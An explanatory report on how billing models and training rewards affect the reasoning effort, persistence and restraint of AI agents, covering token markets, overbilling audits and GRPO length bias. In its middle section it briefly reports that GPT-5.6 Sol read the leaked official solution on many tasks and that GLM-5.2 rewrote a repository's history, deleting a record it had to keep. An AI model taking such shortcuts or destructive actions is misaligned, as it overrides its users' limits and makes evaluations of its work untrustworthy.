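# How market incentives shape the effort, persistence and restraint trained into AI models

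## Effort, persistence and restraint, and who pays for them

Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to large language models, which are programs that generate text and, given suitable tools, act on a computer. A model that works this way over many steps, editing files and running programs, is called an agent. Its developer decides, partly in training and partly afterwards, how much computation it spends on a task, how long it keeps trying after something fails, and where it stops. More computation raises the developer's costs and often the customer's bill. An agent that gives up easily is hard to sell, and one that goes too far can destroy something the customer needed. Commercial pressure therefore affects all three decisions, though not always in the same direction.

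Suppose a user asks an agent to fix a program that crashes on startup. The agent reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program, which crashes again. It can now report that it could not find the fault, try something else, or make changes the user never mentioned, such as rewriting a neighbouring module or deleting a settings file that seems to be in the way.

*Effort* is the computation a model spends on a task. *Persistence* means continuing to work after failed attempts or obstacles. *Restraint* means keeping within what the user asked or allowed, by stopping, asking or leaving something alone. An agent that thinks for ten minutes about a single fix and quits when it fails shows high effort but low persistence. Another might persist through twenty fixes but put little thought into each. Quitting is restraint when the agent does it because the only fix left is to wipe a database,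 but if more work could have finished the job, the agent has stopped early.

Developers already write rules about restraint. OpenAI (2025) states in its Model Spec, a public document on its models' intended behavior, that a model should control side effects and ask clarifying questions when an action depends on a guess about the user's intent. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5*, a guide for companies that build on that model, includes the instruction "A bug fix doesn't need surrounding cleanup", which applies exactly to the case of the crashing program.

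### Why more thinking helps, and why it helps less and less

The main models of both companies are reasoning models, which are trained to write out intermediate reasoning before they answer. They produce all their text, including this reasoning, in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model uses reasoning tokens to break a request down and weigh several approaches, and one response can take anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them, according to OpenAI's guide for developers. The user normally sees none of this text. The computation used while a model answers is called test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used in training. Customers can adjust it through an effort setting, with levels such as low, medium and high.

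Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* states, "In general, the longer the model thinks, the better the output." Longer reasoning leaves room to try a second approach or catch a slip in the first. Simple arithmetic shows why the benefit of more reasoning tends to shrink. If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and a reliable test can pick out a success, then the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, and attempt number *n* adds only *p*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻¹. With *p* at 30%, the first attempt adds 30 percentage points, the second 21 and the fifth about 7, while every attempt costs the same. In real reasoning, attempts are not fully independent, since later ones often repeat the mistakes of earlier ones.

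Measurements mostly have the same shape. In *Mine Odyssey* (2026), a benchmark of 180 spatial tasks for agents, Claude Opus 5 completed 35.0% of tasks at low effort and 50.6% at max, while the estimated cost per task rose from $10.47 to $19.21. The price of each further percentage point, counted in tokens, nearly tripled along the way. (The middle row and the last column follow from the published figures by arithmetic.)

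| Step in effort | Extra output tokens per task | Gain in success | Extra tokens per point gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to medium | 28,300 | 4.4 points | 6,400 |
| Medium to high | 43,300 | 5.1 points | 8,500 |
| High to max | 105,100 | 6.1 points | 17,200 |

How quickly extra effort stops helping depends on the task and the model. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026), which covers the easy language task of picking the right sense of an English word, GPT-5.5 went from 95.0% at low effort to 95.6% at its highest setting, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano rose from 77.0% to 84.3%. In *SciResearch-Eval* (2026), a test of scientific judgment, however, Claude Opus 5.5 made most of its improvement between high effort and the next level, xhigh, where its median output grew from 5,100 to 47,000 tokens.

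More effort can cost less. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used the organisers' standard software and scored 38.6% at medium effort for $48,090 and 62.7% at max effort for $26,098, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. This is probably because a model that works out the rules sooner wastes fewer turns.

A model can also fail tasks at higher effort that it solved at lower effort. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared effort levels for eight models on four benchmarks. On a benchmark of computer-terminal tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved five tasks at xhigh effort that it had failed at high, but failed eight that it had solved at high. The study ran each task only once per level, so some of the reversals are due to chance. This limitation matters less to customers, who usually run a task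 only once too.

### Where developers set the traits

A developer can set these traits in five places, but only one of them, the training reward, changes the model itself. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores a model's attempts and adjusts its weights to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. A length penalty, which lowers the score as the output gets longer, teaches the model to reason more briefly. Scoring only finished tasks teaches it to keep going. The model carries what it learns into every product that uses it. Customers can try to counter this training with instructions, but they cannot remove it.

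The other four act when the developer serves the model, on weights that stay as they were.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* offers customers a passage that increases persistence when added to the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before the user's messages. The passage tells the model that nobody is watching in real time, that it should retry after errors, and that it should end its turn only when the task is complete or it needs something only the user can provide. A second passage encourages restraint by telling the model to report unrelated bugs without fixing them. Anthropic found that this passage substantially reduced unrequested additions, with no measurable change in task success. The persistence passage can make the model less likely to ask about an ambiguous request, so Anthropic advises customers to check that trade-off on their own tasks.

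As of November 2026, Anthropic offered up to five effort levels and OpenAI up to seven, depending on the model. The default may matter more than the number of levels, because it applies to every request that doesn't specify one. According to *Effort*, a page in Anthropic's technical documentation, most Claude models default to high, but Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 default to medium. A customer who moved from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without changing the setting therefore went from high to medium. A lower default saves computation, but that doesn't prove Anthropic chose it for that reason. The same level can also mean different amounts of thinking on different models.

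A customer who turns effort down may also get less persistence, and turning it up can affect restraint. Anthropic notes that Claude Haiku 5.5 at low effort is more likely to stop early or skip a check when it works from long agent prompts. Sun and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol coding tasks in an environment where the project's history happened to contain the official solution. The model read that solution on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. On a different task, cleaning up a code repository, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 passed in its lower-effort run, but at maximum effort it rewrote the repository's history and removed a record that it had to preserve.

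The two remaining places, automatic selection and usage limits, are easier to overlook. A developer's software can choose the model or the depth of reasoning for each request, as it did for GPT-5. Usage limits cap how much a subscriber can consume in a given period. They don't change how the model behaves on any single attempt, but they end the work once the allowance runs out, however persistent the model is.

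Trained and served behaviour are harder to separate than they appear in this list. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI trained its downloadable gpt-oss models to support three levels of reasoning, and a phrase in the system prompt, such as "Reasoning: low", selects one. The phrase takes effect at serving time, but only because the models were trained to respond to it. With Qwen3, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, the serving software enforces the thinking budget by interrupting the reasoning when the budget runs out, as Sun and colleagues describe. Two effort settings with the same name can therefore work in quite different ways.

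### Who pays for one more attempt

Customers pay for models in three ways: by the token, by flat subscription, or not at all.

Companies that connect their own software to a model usually pay by the token for both the text that goes in and the text that comes out, including hidden reasoning. In an example from *How are reasoning tokens, cached tokens, input tokens, and output tokens counted*, an answer on OpenAI's community forum, a customer is charged for about 3,300 output tokens when a model uses 3,000 reasoning tokens to produce a 300-token answer. If the reasoning uses up the customer's cap on output before the answer begins, OpenAI still charges for it, even though the customer sees nothing. OpenAI therefore suggests that newcomers reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output.

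An agent's bill also grows because the model processes the accumulated history again at each new step. Sun and colleagues looked at coding tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, so extra effort could not add successes. The mean cost per task still rose from $0.27 at the lowest setting to $1.24 at the highest. The number of calls to the model roughly doubled, and input charges rose from $0.17 to $0.60. Under this pricing, the customer pays for each further attempt, and the provider earns a margin on it as long as the price exceeds the cost of serving. *Test-Time Compute Games* (Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) builds a formal model of the token market on that assumption.

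Under a flat subscription, the customer pays a fixed fee for use up to a limit, and the provider bears the computing cost of each additional attempt. Each attempt also uses up some of the subscriber's allowance. Anthropic says that choosing a lower effort level in Claude Code, its coding agent, means less thinking but lower latency and "fewer usage limit hits". Subscribers therefore have more reason to economise when they are close to the limit.

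The provider pays the full computing cost of free use, and any return is indirect, for instance when a free user later subscribes. This gives the provider a reason to keep free answers cheap. *Our approach to the Model Spec* states that OpenAI intends to optimise responses for the user's benefit and not for revenue, but this aim does not determine how much computation a free user gets.

Users also spend time waiting, however they are billed. Sun and colleagues valued that time at $33.54 an hour, the mean American wage. For GPT-5.6 Terra, another OpenAI model, waiting made up over 80% of the total cost on terminal tasks at every setting they compared. This assumes the user is idle throughout, and the loss is much smaller for someone who does something else during the run.

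### Should the agent try again?

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose the agent with the crashing program has failed several times and could make one more attempt. That attempt has a 10% chance of producing a result worth $20 to the user. It costs the provider $0.60 in computation, and the provider, which bills by the token, charges $0.80 for it. There is also a 0.2% chance that the agent breaks something and causes $1,000 of damage, a loss the user would bear.

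The expected benefit of continuing is $2.00 (10% of $20), and the expected damage is also $2.00 (0.2% of $1,000). A user who pays by the token should stop, because the $0.80 charge for the attempt leaves an expected loss of $0.80. If the agent continues, the provider billing that user gains $0.20, which is the $0.80 charge minus the provider's $0.60 cost. A provider paid a flat fee receives nothing extra for the attempt and loses $0.60.

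| Expected gain from one more attempt | With the risk of damage | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| User billed by the token | −$0.80 | +$1.20 |
| Provider billing by the token | +$0.20 | +$0.20 |
| User on a flat fee, within the limit | $0.00 | +$2.00 |
| Provider on a flat fee | −$0.60 | −$0.60 |
| User and provider together | −$0.60 | +$1.40 |

Without the risk of damage, the user should continue under either billing arrangement, but the provider's gain or loss stays the same. Whether another attempt is reckless or clearly worth making, the provider earns money from it under per-token billing and loses money on it under a flat fee. With the risk present, stopping is best for the two parties together, and the flat-fee provider also has an interest in stopping, but only because computation costs money and not because anyone weighed the damage. If the damage fell on a third party, the user who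 pays by the token would also want to continue, at +$1.20.

The example leaves out lost customers, reputation and liability, and fairly small losses of these kinds can reverse a provider's incentive. If each $1,000 accident also cost the token-billing provider more than $100 in refunds, legal claims or departing customers, the expected loss would exceed the $0.20 margin, and the provider would want the agent to stop. The risk of losing customers also gives the flat-fee provider a reason to continue when the attempt is safe. Suppose a subscriber is worth $200 in future profit. If giving up makes that subscriber 0.3 percentage points more likely to cancel, the provider's expected loss is $0.60, the same amount the attempt would have cost.

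These corrections work only as far as customers notice what happened, and often they cannot. Sun and colleagues, several of whom work at Together AI, which sells computing for running models, call reasoning effort a "credence good", the economists' term for a service whose necessity the buyer cannot judge even afterwards. A car owner, for example, can tell that a repaired car runs again, but not whether it needed the new part. Similarly, a user can see that a program no longer crashes, but not whether the last ten minutes of billed reasoning helped fix it. Damage such as a deleted file is easier to notice, so customers can more easily hold it against the provider.

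## Billing by the token and the incentive to compute more

When customers cannot tell how much reasoning a task needed, a provider that bills by the token can profit by selling them more than the task was worth. Artola Velasco and colleagues built a formal model of this market and showed that it can use more computation than it should, even when each provider does all the computation it bills for and users know at least roughly how good its answers are.

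### The token market as a game

In the model, several providers play a game in the economists' sense, where each one's earnings depend on the others' choices as well as its own. Each provider runs its own language model and picks a compute level θ, such as how long the model reasons or how many answers it generates before returning the best one. Each kind of task is a separate game, so a provider can use a lot of compute on mathematics and very little on looking up facts.

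The compute level fixes three average amounts, all in dollars. Quality, *q*(θ), is what the answer is worth to the user, *p*(θ) is its price, and *c*(θ) is what the provider spends to generate it. The rest follows from these:

- The user's value is quality minus price, *q* − *p*.
- The provider's profit is its market share times its margin, *s* × (*p* − *c*).
- Social welfare, the combined gain of users and providers, is quality minus generation cost, *q* − *c*, weighted by market share. The price drops out because it only moves money from one side to the other.

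In the model, more compute never lowers quality, and it raises price, cost and margin. The whole argument depends on the assumption that margin rises with compute.

Users choose a provider by the value it offers. In the simplest version, they are perfectly rational and all choose the provider that offers the most value. In a more realistic version, they compare offers imprecisely, and a provider's share of users is proportional to e^(β*V*), where *V* is the value it offers and β measures how precisely users compare offers. Users can also turn down every offer.

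### Two providers with two modes each

A small example from the paper shows the problem. Two providers compete for one user, who values each percentage point of accuracy at $0.02. Both charge 25% more than their costs, and both can run their model in a low-compute or a high-compute mode. (Some of the entries follow from the published figures by arithmetic.)

| | Provider 1, low | Provider 1, high | Provider 2, low | Provider 2, high |
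|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Worth to the user | $1.40 | $1.80 | $1.00 | $1.90 |
| Generation cost | $0.25 | $1.00 | $0.50 | $10.00 |
| Price | $0.3125 | $1.25 | $0.625 | $12.50 |
| User's value | $1.0875 | $0.55 | $0.375 | −$10.60 |
| Profit if chosen | $0.0625 | $0.25 | $0.125 | $2.50 |
| Welfare if chosen | $1.15 | $0.80 | $0.50 | −$8.10 |

Provider 2 can never offer the user more than $0.375. Provider 1 beats that in either mode, so it keeps the customer either way and can choose the more profitable mode. Switching from low to high raises its profit from $0.0625 to $0.25. Welfare falls by $0.35, from $1.15 to $0.80, because the extra 20 points of accuracy are worth $0.40 to the user but cost $0.75 to produce. The user is $0.5375 worse off and the provider is $0.1875 better off.

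A stronger rival would change the outcome. If provider 2 could run its low mode for $0.30 instead of $0.50, it would charge $0.375 and leave the user with $0.625 of net value. That is more than provider 1's high mode offers, so provider 1 would have to return to its low mode, which is also the best mode for society. Artola Velasco and colleagues prove that, in general, when users are perfectly rational, the provider able to offer the most value takes the whole market, then raises its compute to the highest level that still beats the best offer any rival could make. How much compute it wastes therefore depends on how far behind its rivals are.

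### Why the market settles, and why it settles in the wrong place

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no provider can gain by departing alone. To show that this market always has one, the paper constructs a single number, called a potential, that rises every time some provider makes a profitable change. With perfectly rational users it is

Φ = log(leader's margin) + *C* × (value offered by the runner-up),

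where *C* is a large constant. Only two kinds of change are profitable. The leader can turn up its compute without losing the lead, which raises its margin and leaves the runner-up's offer alone. Or another provider can overtake the leader. The old leader's offer then becomes the runner-up's, so that value rises, and *C* is large enough to outweigh any drop in the margin. Since there are only finitely many combinations of compute levels, Φ cannot keep rising forever. The adjustments stop, and the point where they stop is an equilibrium. A similar potential covers users who compare imprecisely.

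This point need not be the best one for society. Welfare is highest when compute stops once a further step would add more to cost than to quality, but the leading provider keeps adding compute past that level as long as its customers stay. Users can also pick the wrong provider, because they compare quality with price and don't see the provider's cost. A provider with a low markup can therefore win a customer from one whose answers would have created more total value.

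### What the simulated markets showed

Artola Velasco and colleagues then simulated markets in which providers served real models. In one set of markets, nine providers each served a small model without built-in reasoning, four from Meta's Llama family and five from Alibaba's Qwen family. In a separate set, three providers served small reasoning models trained on the outputs of the larger DeepSeek-R1. The tasks were grade-school and competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, and open questions about common misconceptions. The models without reasoning could generate between 1 and 64 answers per question and return the best or the most common one. Each provider started at the lowest compute level, and then one provider at a time moved a step towards its most profitable level.

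The paper measures waste by the price of anarchy, which is the highest achievable welfare divided by the welfare at equilibrium. On grade-school mathematics, the market of nine providers reached equilibrium after 44 steps with a price of anarchy of 1.19. The paper's headline claim that the market is up to 19% inefficient comes from this figure. A ratio of 1.19 means that users and providers together lost 16% of the achievable welfare. In the market of three reasoning models, they lost about 0.6%.

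These results depend heavily on how well users compare offers. The next table shows the results on grade-school mathematics when providers return the best of several answers, with welfare in thousandths of a dollar per question.

| How sharply users compare (β) | Answers generated per question | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 32 | 4.7 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 5.8 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 7.2 |

The 16% loss is in the middle row. The paper bases that row's β on behavioural experiments, which imply a range from about 800 to 3,200 at these stakes. When users compare providers almost perfectly, welfare approaches 7.3, the most any single provider could generate. In these simulations, most of the waste arises because users don't notice small differences in value, so providers lose few customers by overspending on compute.

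The amounts at stake are tiny. Artola Velasco and colleagues describe accuracy as worth $0.008 per percentage point on this task, but their published totals fit a value of $0.008 for a fully correct answer. Equilibrium welfare fell about 38% short of the best provider's maximum when they halved that value, and about 10% short when they doubled it. Overspending on compute is a larger share of the total when the answer is worth little, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about an agent that works for an hour on something valuable.

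The low figure for reasoning models is also weaker evidence than it looks. These models had no effort control, so the researchers generated 32 answers per question and sorted them by length into five groups, treating each group as a compute level. They discarded every answer longer than 2,048 tokens, which left 58.5% of the answers on grade-school mathematics, 11.1% on the science questions and 3.1% on competition mathematics. The experiment could therefore hardly have detected any computation that providers waste on very long reasoning.

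### An auction in place of a price list

As a remedy, the paper proposes a reverse second-price auction, in which sellers bid for the buyer. A user sends a small set of typical questions to an independent platform. Each provider decides how much compute it would use, estimates the quality it would reach, and bids that quality and a price. The platform gives the task to the provider whose bid offers the most value, meaning quality minus price. The user then pays the winner's quality minus the value of the second-best bid, so the winner's own price doesn't affect what it receives.

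Under this rule, a provider does best by bidding its true cost and choosing the compute level that maximizes quality minus cost. In the example with two providers, provider 1 would bid its low mode at cost, offering $1.15, and provider 2 would offer $0.50. Provider 1 wins and receives $1.40 − $0.50 = $0.90, for a profit of $0.65. If it had used the high mode, it would have received $1.30 and kept only $0.30. The rule therefore removes the incentive to overspend and returns welfare to $1.15.

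The user in this example gets $0.50, slightly less than the $0.55 left over in the wasteful market, because the auction guarantees the user only as much as the second-best provider could offer, and here that provider is weak. In the paper's simulations, however, users gained. On grade-school mathematics, the auction cut the number of answers per question from 16 to 2 and raised user value by 29%, while providers earned 28% less. With the reasoning models, user value rose by 2.8% and the providers' profit tripled. Providers have little reason to set up such a platform themselves if they stand to lose 28% of their profit in some markets, although they might join one that attracted many users.

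The mechanism also depends on measuring quality. The paper suggests that the platform sample the winner's answers and base the payment on their quality, which works for code with tests but not yet for much open-ended work. Providers could collude on their bids, as bidders in other second-price auctions have done. Nobody has tried the mechanism with real providers.

### When extra tokens stop adding profit

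The model applies only if the provider's margin grows with every step up in compute. Under a flat subscription, the margin shrinks instead. Suppose provider 1 charges a fixed $0.3125 in either mode, and better software has cut the cost of its high mode from $1.00 to $0.40. The high mode is now worthwhile, since it adds $0.40 of quality for $0.15 of extra computation. But offering it would turn the provider's profit of $0.0625 into a loss of $0.0875, and the provider can keep the customer with the low mode. A provider that charges a flat fee, or nothing, therefore tends to compute too little.

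Even under per-token billing, the incentive can be weaker than the model implies. A provider whose chips are fully busy sells the same number of tokens whether they go into one long answer or three short ones. The model also treats the number of questions as fixed, so a provider can gain customers only from its rivals or from people who would otherwise not use any provider. But customers may buy many more tasks if each one is cheaper. Fortune (2026) reported in June that the price of a token had dropped more than 90% since 2023, while spending on language models had doubled since late 2025. Torsten Slok, the chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, attributes the increased spending to companies running more agents and automating more work as tokens get cheaper. Better language models must account for some of the growth too, but if he is even partly right, a provider can earn more by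 making each task cheaper.

Many real providers compete by cutting their price per token, but those in the model cannot. The model's providers also decide alone how much compute to use, while customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can often choose an effort level themselves. Even then, the provider controls the default, the number of tokens that each level uses, and any automatic selection. Artola Velasco and colleagues infer the profit motive from how billing works and document no case of a company that raised its compute in order to earn more.

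This argument is about decisions made at serving time. The paper compares a provider's move in the game to a minor release that changes how a model uses test-time compute without training it further. Applying the argument to training takes an extra step, because a model trained to reason at length will also do so in subscriptions and free services, where each extra token loses the company money. A company that sells through all of these channels therefore has less reason to train for length than the game implies for one that bills only by the token.

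### Padding, miscounting and cheaper substitutes

A dishonest provider has options that the game leaves out. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes reporting a false token count from adding worthless material to the hidden reasoning. The count can be wrong even when the customer sees every word, because a model's vocabulary usually allows several ways to split the same text into tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025), an earlier paper with the same first author as the game, showed that a provider can overcharge significantly by reporting a split with more tokens than the model produced. The paper proposed charging by the character, since the number of characters is the same however the provider splits the text.

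That remedy does not help with reasoning the customer never sees. *CoIn* (2025) proposed that an outside auditor check the hidden tokens against verifiable commitments from the provider and test whether the reasoning is relevant to the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) instead tried to estimate how long the reasoning should have been. *Token Inflation* (2026) reported that a provider could pass CoIn's checks while inflating token counts by 1,469% on average. A separate statistical audit allowed a net inflation of 50.85% even when all the reasoning was visible.

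Auditing is even harder when the provider did the extra work. One common way to use test-time compute is to generate several lines of reasoning, stop once the result is clear, and take the most frequent answer. *Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) proves that a provider can bill for lines of reasoning it didn't need and still produce a record that looks exactly like an honest one, so no audit of that record can reliably detect the overbilling.

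There is less evidence about actual services. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, studied changes that a provider could make without the customer seeing them, from a hidden instruction to further training. Each of the five changes they tried made the output of four open models more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only 1.88 percentage points. To detect such changes from outside, they send each question twice, once unchanged and once with an addition that encourages a longer answer. The addition makes a normal service's answers much longer, but has less effect on a service that has already stretched its answers, because they have less room to grow. In tests the method caught 85.1% of the manipulation on average, with false alarms below 2%.

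Chen and colleagues then applied it to 15 real services, and 7 of them behaved as a service with stretched answers would. This doesn't prove that any of the seven meant to inflate bills, because the definition covers every undisclosed change that lengthens billed output, even one the provider made to improve its answers, such as a standing instruction to be thorough. The definition also covers only text that the customer can see, not hidden reasoning.

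In substitution, by contrast, the provider computes less than the customer paid for. A provider might advertise the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama and answer with the 70-billion version or a compressed copy, as *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes. Substitution is hard to detect when only a few answers are substituted, though detection has improved. *API-TAIL* (2026) examines only the returned text. When a provider answered 10% of requests with another model, the test detected it at least 69% of the time for 13 of 16 substitutes, and it wrongly flagged honest services no more than 6.9% of the time. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an auditor needed about 72 queries to detect that a compressed copy of a very small model was producing 10% of the answers, but only with a well-chosen type of question.

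Per-token billing rewards both padding and substitution. The provider's profit is the number of billed tokens times the margin on each. Padding increases the number of tokens, and substituting a cheaper model increases the margin. The formal game equates more tokens with more computation, but a dishonest provider profits most from a long answer generated by a cheap model, which can mean more tokens and less computation.

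### Fewer tokens as a selling point

Providers also seem to have reasons to keep answers short. In August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both encouraging customers to judge models by the cost of a finished task instead of the cost of a token, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch New Metric* (2026). They argue that an expensive model can be cheaper overall if it gets the task right on the first attempt.

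This is a sales argument that suits companies whose tokens cost more than their rivals', but it has some outside support. The newsletter The Signal summarised a study of 246 tasks by AlphaSense, a company that sells market research software, in which expensive American models finished complex work for less money in total than cheap Chinese ones because they needed fewer tokens and steps. The comparison can also count against the companies that promote it. The investor Tunguz (2026) noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored within a point of each other on a widely used index of model ability, but running the index cost $3,357 on GPT-5.5 and $4,685 on Opus 4.8, which gives buyers a reason to prefer GPT-5.5.

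Buyers seem to be watching their bills. In September, Fortune (2026) reported data from Ramp, a company that handles corporate spending, showing that the effective price American businesses paid per million tokens had fallen about 41% since March, from $1.15 to $0.68. The share of usage going to the most advanced models dropped from about 53% in early August to 45% by September, which probably accounts for part of the lower average price. The top 1% of spenders also cut their spending per employee by nearly 10% in August.

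This is consistent with the game, where simulated customers who compared offers more sharply also got providers to use less compute. It is still unclear how well customers can compare offers in practice, but so far they can't do it very well for coding agents. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that the most expensive run on a given problem used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest run with the same model, and that higher token use did not bring higher success. A customer would need many runs to notice that one provider's agent uses 20% more tokens than it should.

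The right amount of compute also varies with the task and with how the customer describes it. Across 151 test runs, *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) found that reasoning gave the most benefit per token on problems that require a chain of inferences, and less on recalling facts or on tests that models already pass. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), an agent that worked from the original bug report fixed one fault in 47% of runs at low effort and in 99% at high effort. When the researchers rewrote the report as a structured specification, the agent succeeded 99.6% of the time overall. A customer who saw only the original runs would have concluded that the task needed high effort, although a clearer request would have worked as well.

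### Whether a finished task has become cheaper

If competition on cost per task were strong, the price of a finished task should fall along with the price of a token. Studies disagree on whether it has. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) multiplied the number of tokens models used on three benchmarks by the lowest price per token available at the time, for the period from April 2024 to November 2025. Among models that were the cheapest at their level of performance, the price of reaching a given score fell about 5-fold a year on graduate-level science questions and about 12-fold a year on competition mathematics. On a benchmark of real software faults, their estimate was also close to 5-fold, but they had only 13 data points, and the 90% interval runs from a price increase to a 32-fold drop.

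In a 2026 price index built from 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models, quality-adjusted token prices fell by about half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased the number of tokens per task faster than the price per token fell.

The two results probably describe different buyers. Someone who needs only last year's performance and buys the cheapest model that delivers it pays far less than before, but someone who always buys the newest reasoning model does not. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best available model on their benchmarks rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year. In their illustration, a token becomes ten times cheaper, but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as many tokens, so the bill goes up tenfold.

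The game predicts that token use per task will grow when providers earn a margin on every token. The same growth would be expected if customers wanted better answers and were willing to pay for them. Neither dataset can separate the two explanations, because posted prices and token counts do not show whether customers would have chosen shorter answers.

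## How training rewards set the length of a model's reasoning

Training determines much of a model's token use before any customer sees a price. For example, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a research model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, produced steadily longer reasoning during reinforcement learning, although its reward did not depend on length.

### Longer reasoning without a reward for length

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training a base model, which had only learned to continue text, on problems in mathematics, coding and logic with answers that a program can check. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags.

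For each question the model wrote 16 answers, and a training method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) compared them with each other. Each answer gets an "advantage", which is its reward *r* measured against the rest of its group:

*A* = (*r* − group average) / group standard deviation

If 4 of the 16 answers are correct and we ignore the format reward, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer therefore has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong answer about −0.58. GRPO then adjusts the weights to make the text of the correct answers more likely and the text of the wrong ones less likely.

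If the model went back and checked a step in most of its correct answers, training makes checking more likely, and checking takes tokens. A correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets the same reward as one of 1,000, so the reward does not discourage length. As training went on, DeepSeek-R1-Zero reflected more and tried more alternatives, and its accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek capped the length of each answer and raised the cap from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens late in training. Length and accuracy both jumped at that point, so the old cap had probably been cutting off some answers that would have been correct.

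The extra reasoning also appears where the model doesn't need it. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) followed questions that a model already answered correctly every time at the start of GRPO training. The answers still grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "however" became more common on easy and hard problems alike. When every answer to a question is correct, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so these questions provided no training signal for longer answers. The change most likely spread from harder questions.

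How long a model's reasoning becomes depends on the task. In *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), which trained models to write very long texts, reasoning stopped getting longer once it was long enough to produce good text reliably. Further planning added little and used up space that the text needed.

Rewarding length directly works badly. *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models* (2025) tested several ways of encouraging longer responses. All of them increased length, but all except one clearly hurt performance, and fewer responses finished.

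Developers trained older chat models with a reward model, a program that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, and these programs favoured long answers. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward based purely on length reproduced most of the improvement from this kind of training. DeepSeek guarded against this bias when it later trained its released model, DeepSeek-R1, to be helpful in general conversation. It built its reward model from pairs of answers with comparable lengths and scored helpfulness only on the final summary, not on the reasoning.

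### A division that favours long wrong answers

Part of the growth in reasoning may be an accident of the training formula. The usual form of GRPO averages the update over the tokens in each answer, which means dividing by the answer's length. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that this division favours short answers when they are correct and long answers when they are wrong. With the advantages from the example above, each token gets the following weight:

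| | 1,000-token answer | 5,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct (advantage +1.73) | +0.00173 | +0.00035 |
| Wrong (advantage −0.58) | −0.00058 | −0.00012 |

Each token in a wrong answer of 5,000 tokens receives a fifth of the penalty it would receive in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens. Over many updates, the model's wrong answers therefore tend to get longer. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) provides evidence for this by comparing two versions of a simpler training method. The version that learned from both correct and incorrect answers produced longer outputs than the version that learned only from correct ones.

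Liu and colleagues corrected the formula by replacing each answer's length with a constant and dropping the division by the standard deviation. They then trained a small Qwen model on competition mathematics with the original GRPO and with the corrected version, which they call Dr. GRPO. Responses grew longer under both as the reward rose, but under the original formula they kept growing even when the reward was improving more slowly. The correction limited this growth and made wrong answers on the test benchmarks substantially shorter, without reducing accuracy.

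This suggests that some of the growth in length comes from useful learning and some from the bias. It is uncertain how much the bias affected DeepSeek's own model, because the version of the formula in *DeepSeek-R1* does not divide by the length of the answer.

Nobody seems to have introduced the bias on purpose. Liu and colleagues also found it in all five open-source implementations they checked of PPO, an older training method whose published formula doesn't include the division. They suspect that programmers carried the division over from pretraining, where every block has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, now recommends Dr. GRPO when responses keep getting longer without getting more accurate. A company that sold a model with this fault would bill customers for extra tokens it hadn't intended the model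 to produce.

### When longer reasoning lowers accuracy

Researchers call reasoning that runs longer than the task needs "overthinking". *Stop Overthinking* (2025), a survey of ways to shorten reasoning, describes the harm as longer waits and exceeded computing budgets. DeepSeek acknowledges that its model still overthinks some simple questions.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which longer reasoning makes answers less accurate. They tested nine reasoning models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba. In the controlled tests, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning, either as a number of tokens or as one of OpenAI's effort levels. In the natural tests, they didn't specify an amount. They collected five answers to each question, ranked them from shortest to longest reasoning, and compared accuracy at each rank.

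In one almost trivial task, the prompt mentioned two objects, such as an apple and an orange, added between one and five irrelevant statements about probability, and asked how many fruits there were. The answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% right with little or no reasoning, but only about 85–90% when it reasoned at length. When the distractions were pieces of computer code, its accuracy in the controlled tests fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 improved with more reasoning on the code version, so the effect depends on the model as well as the task.

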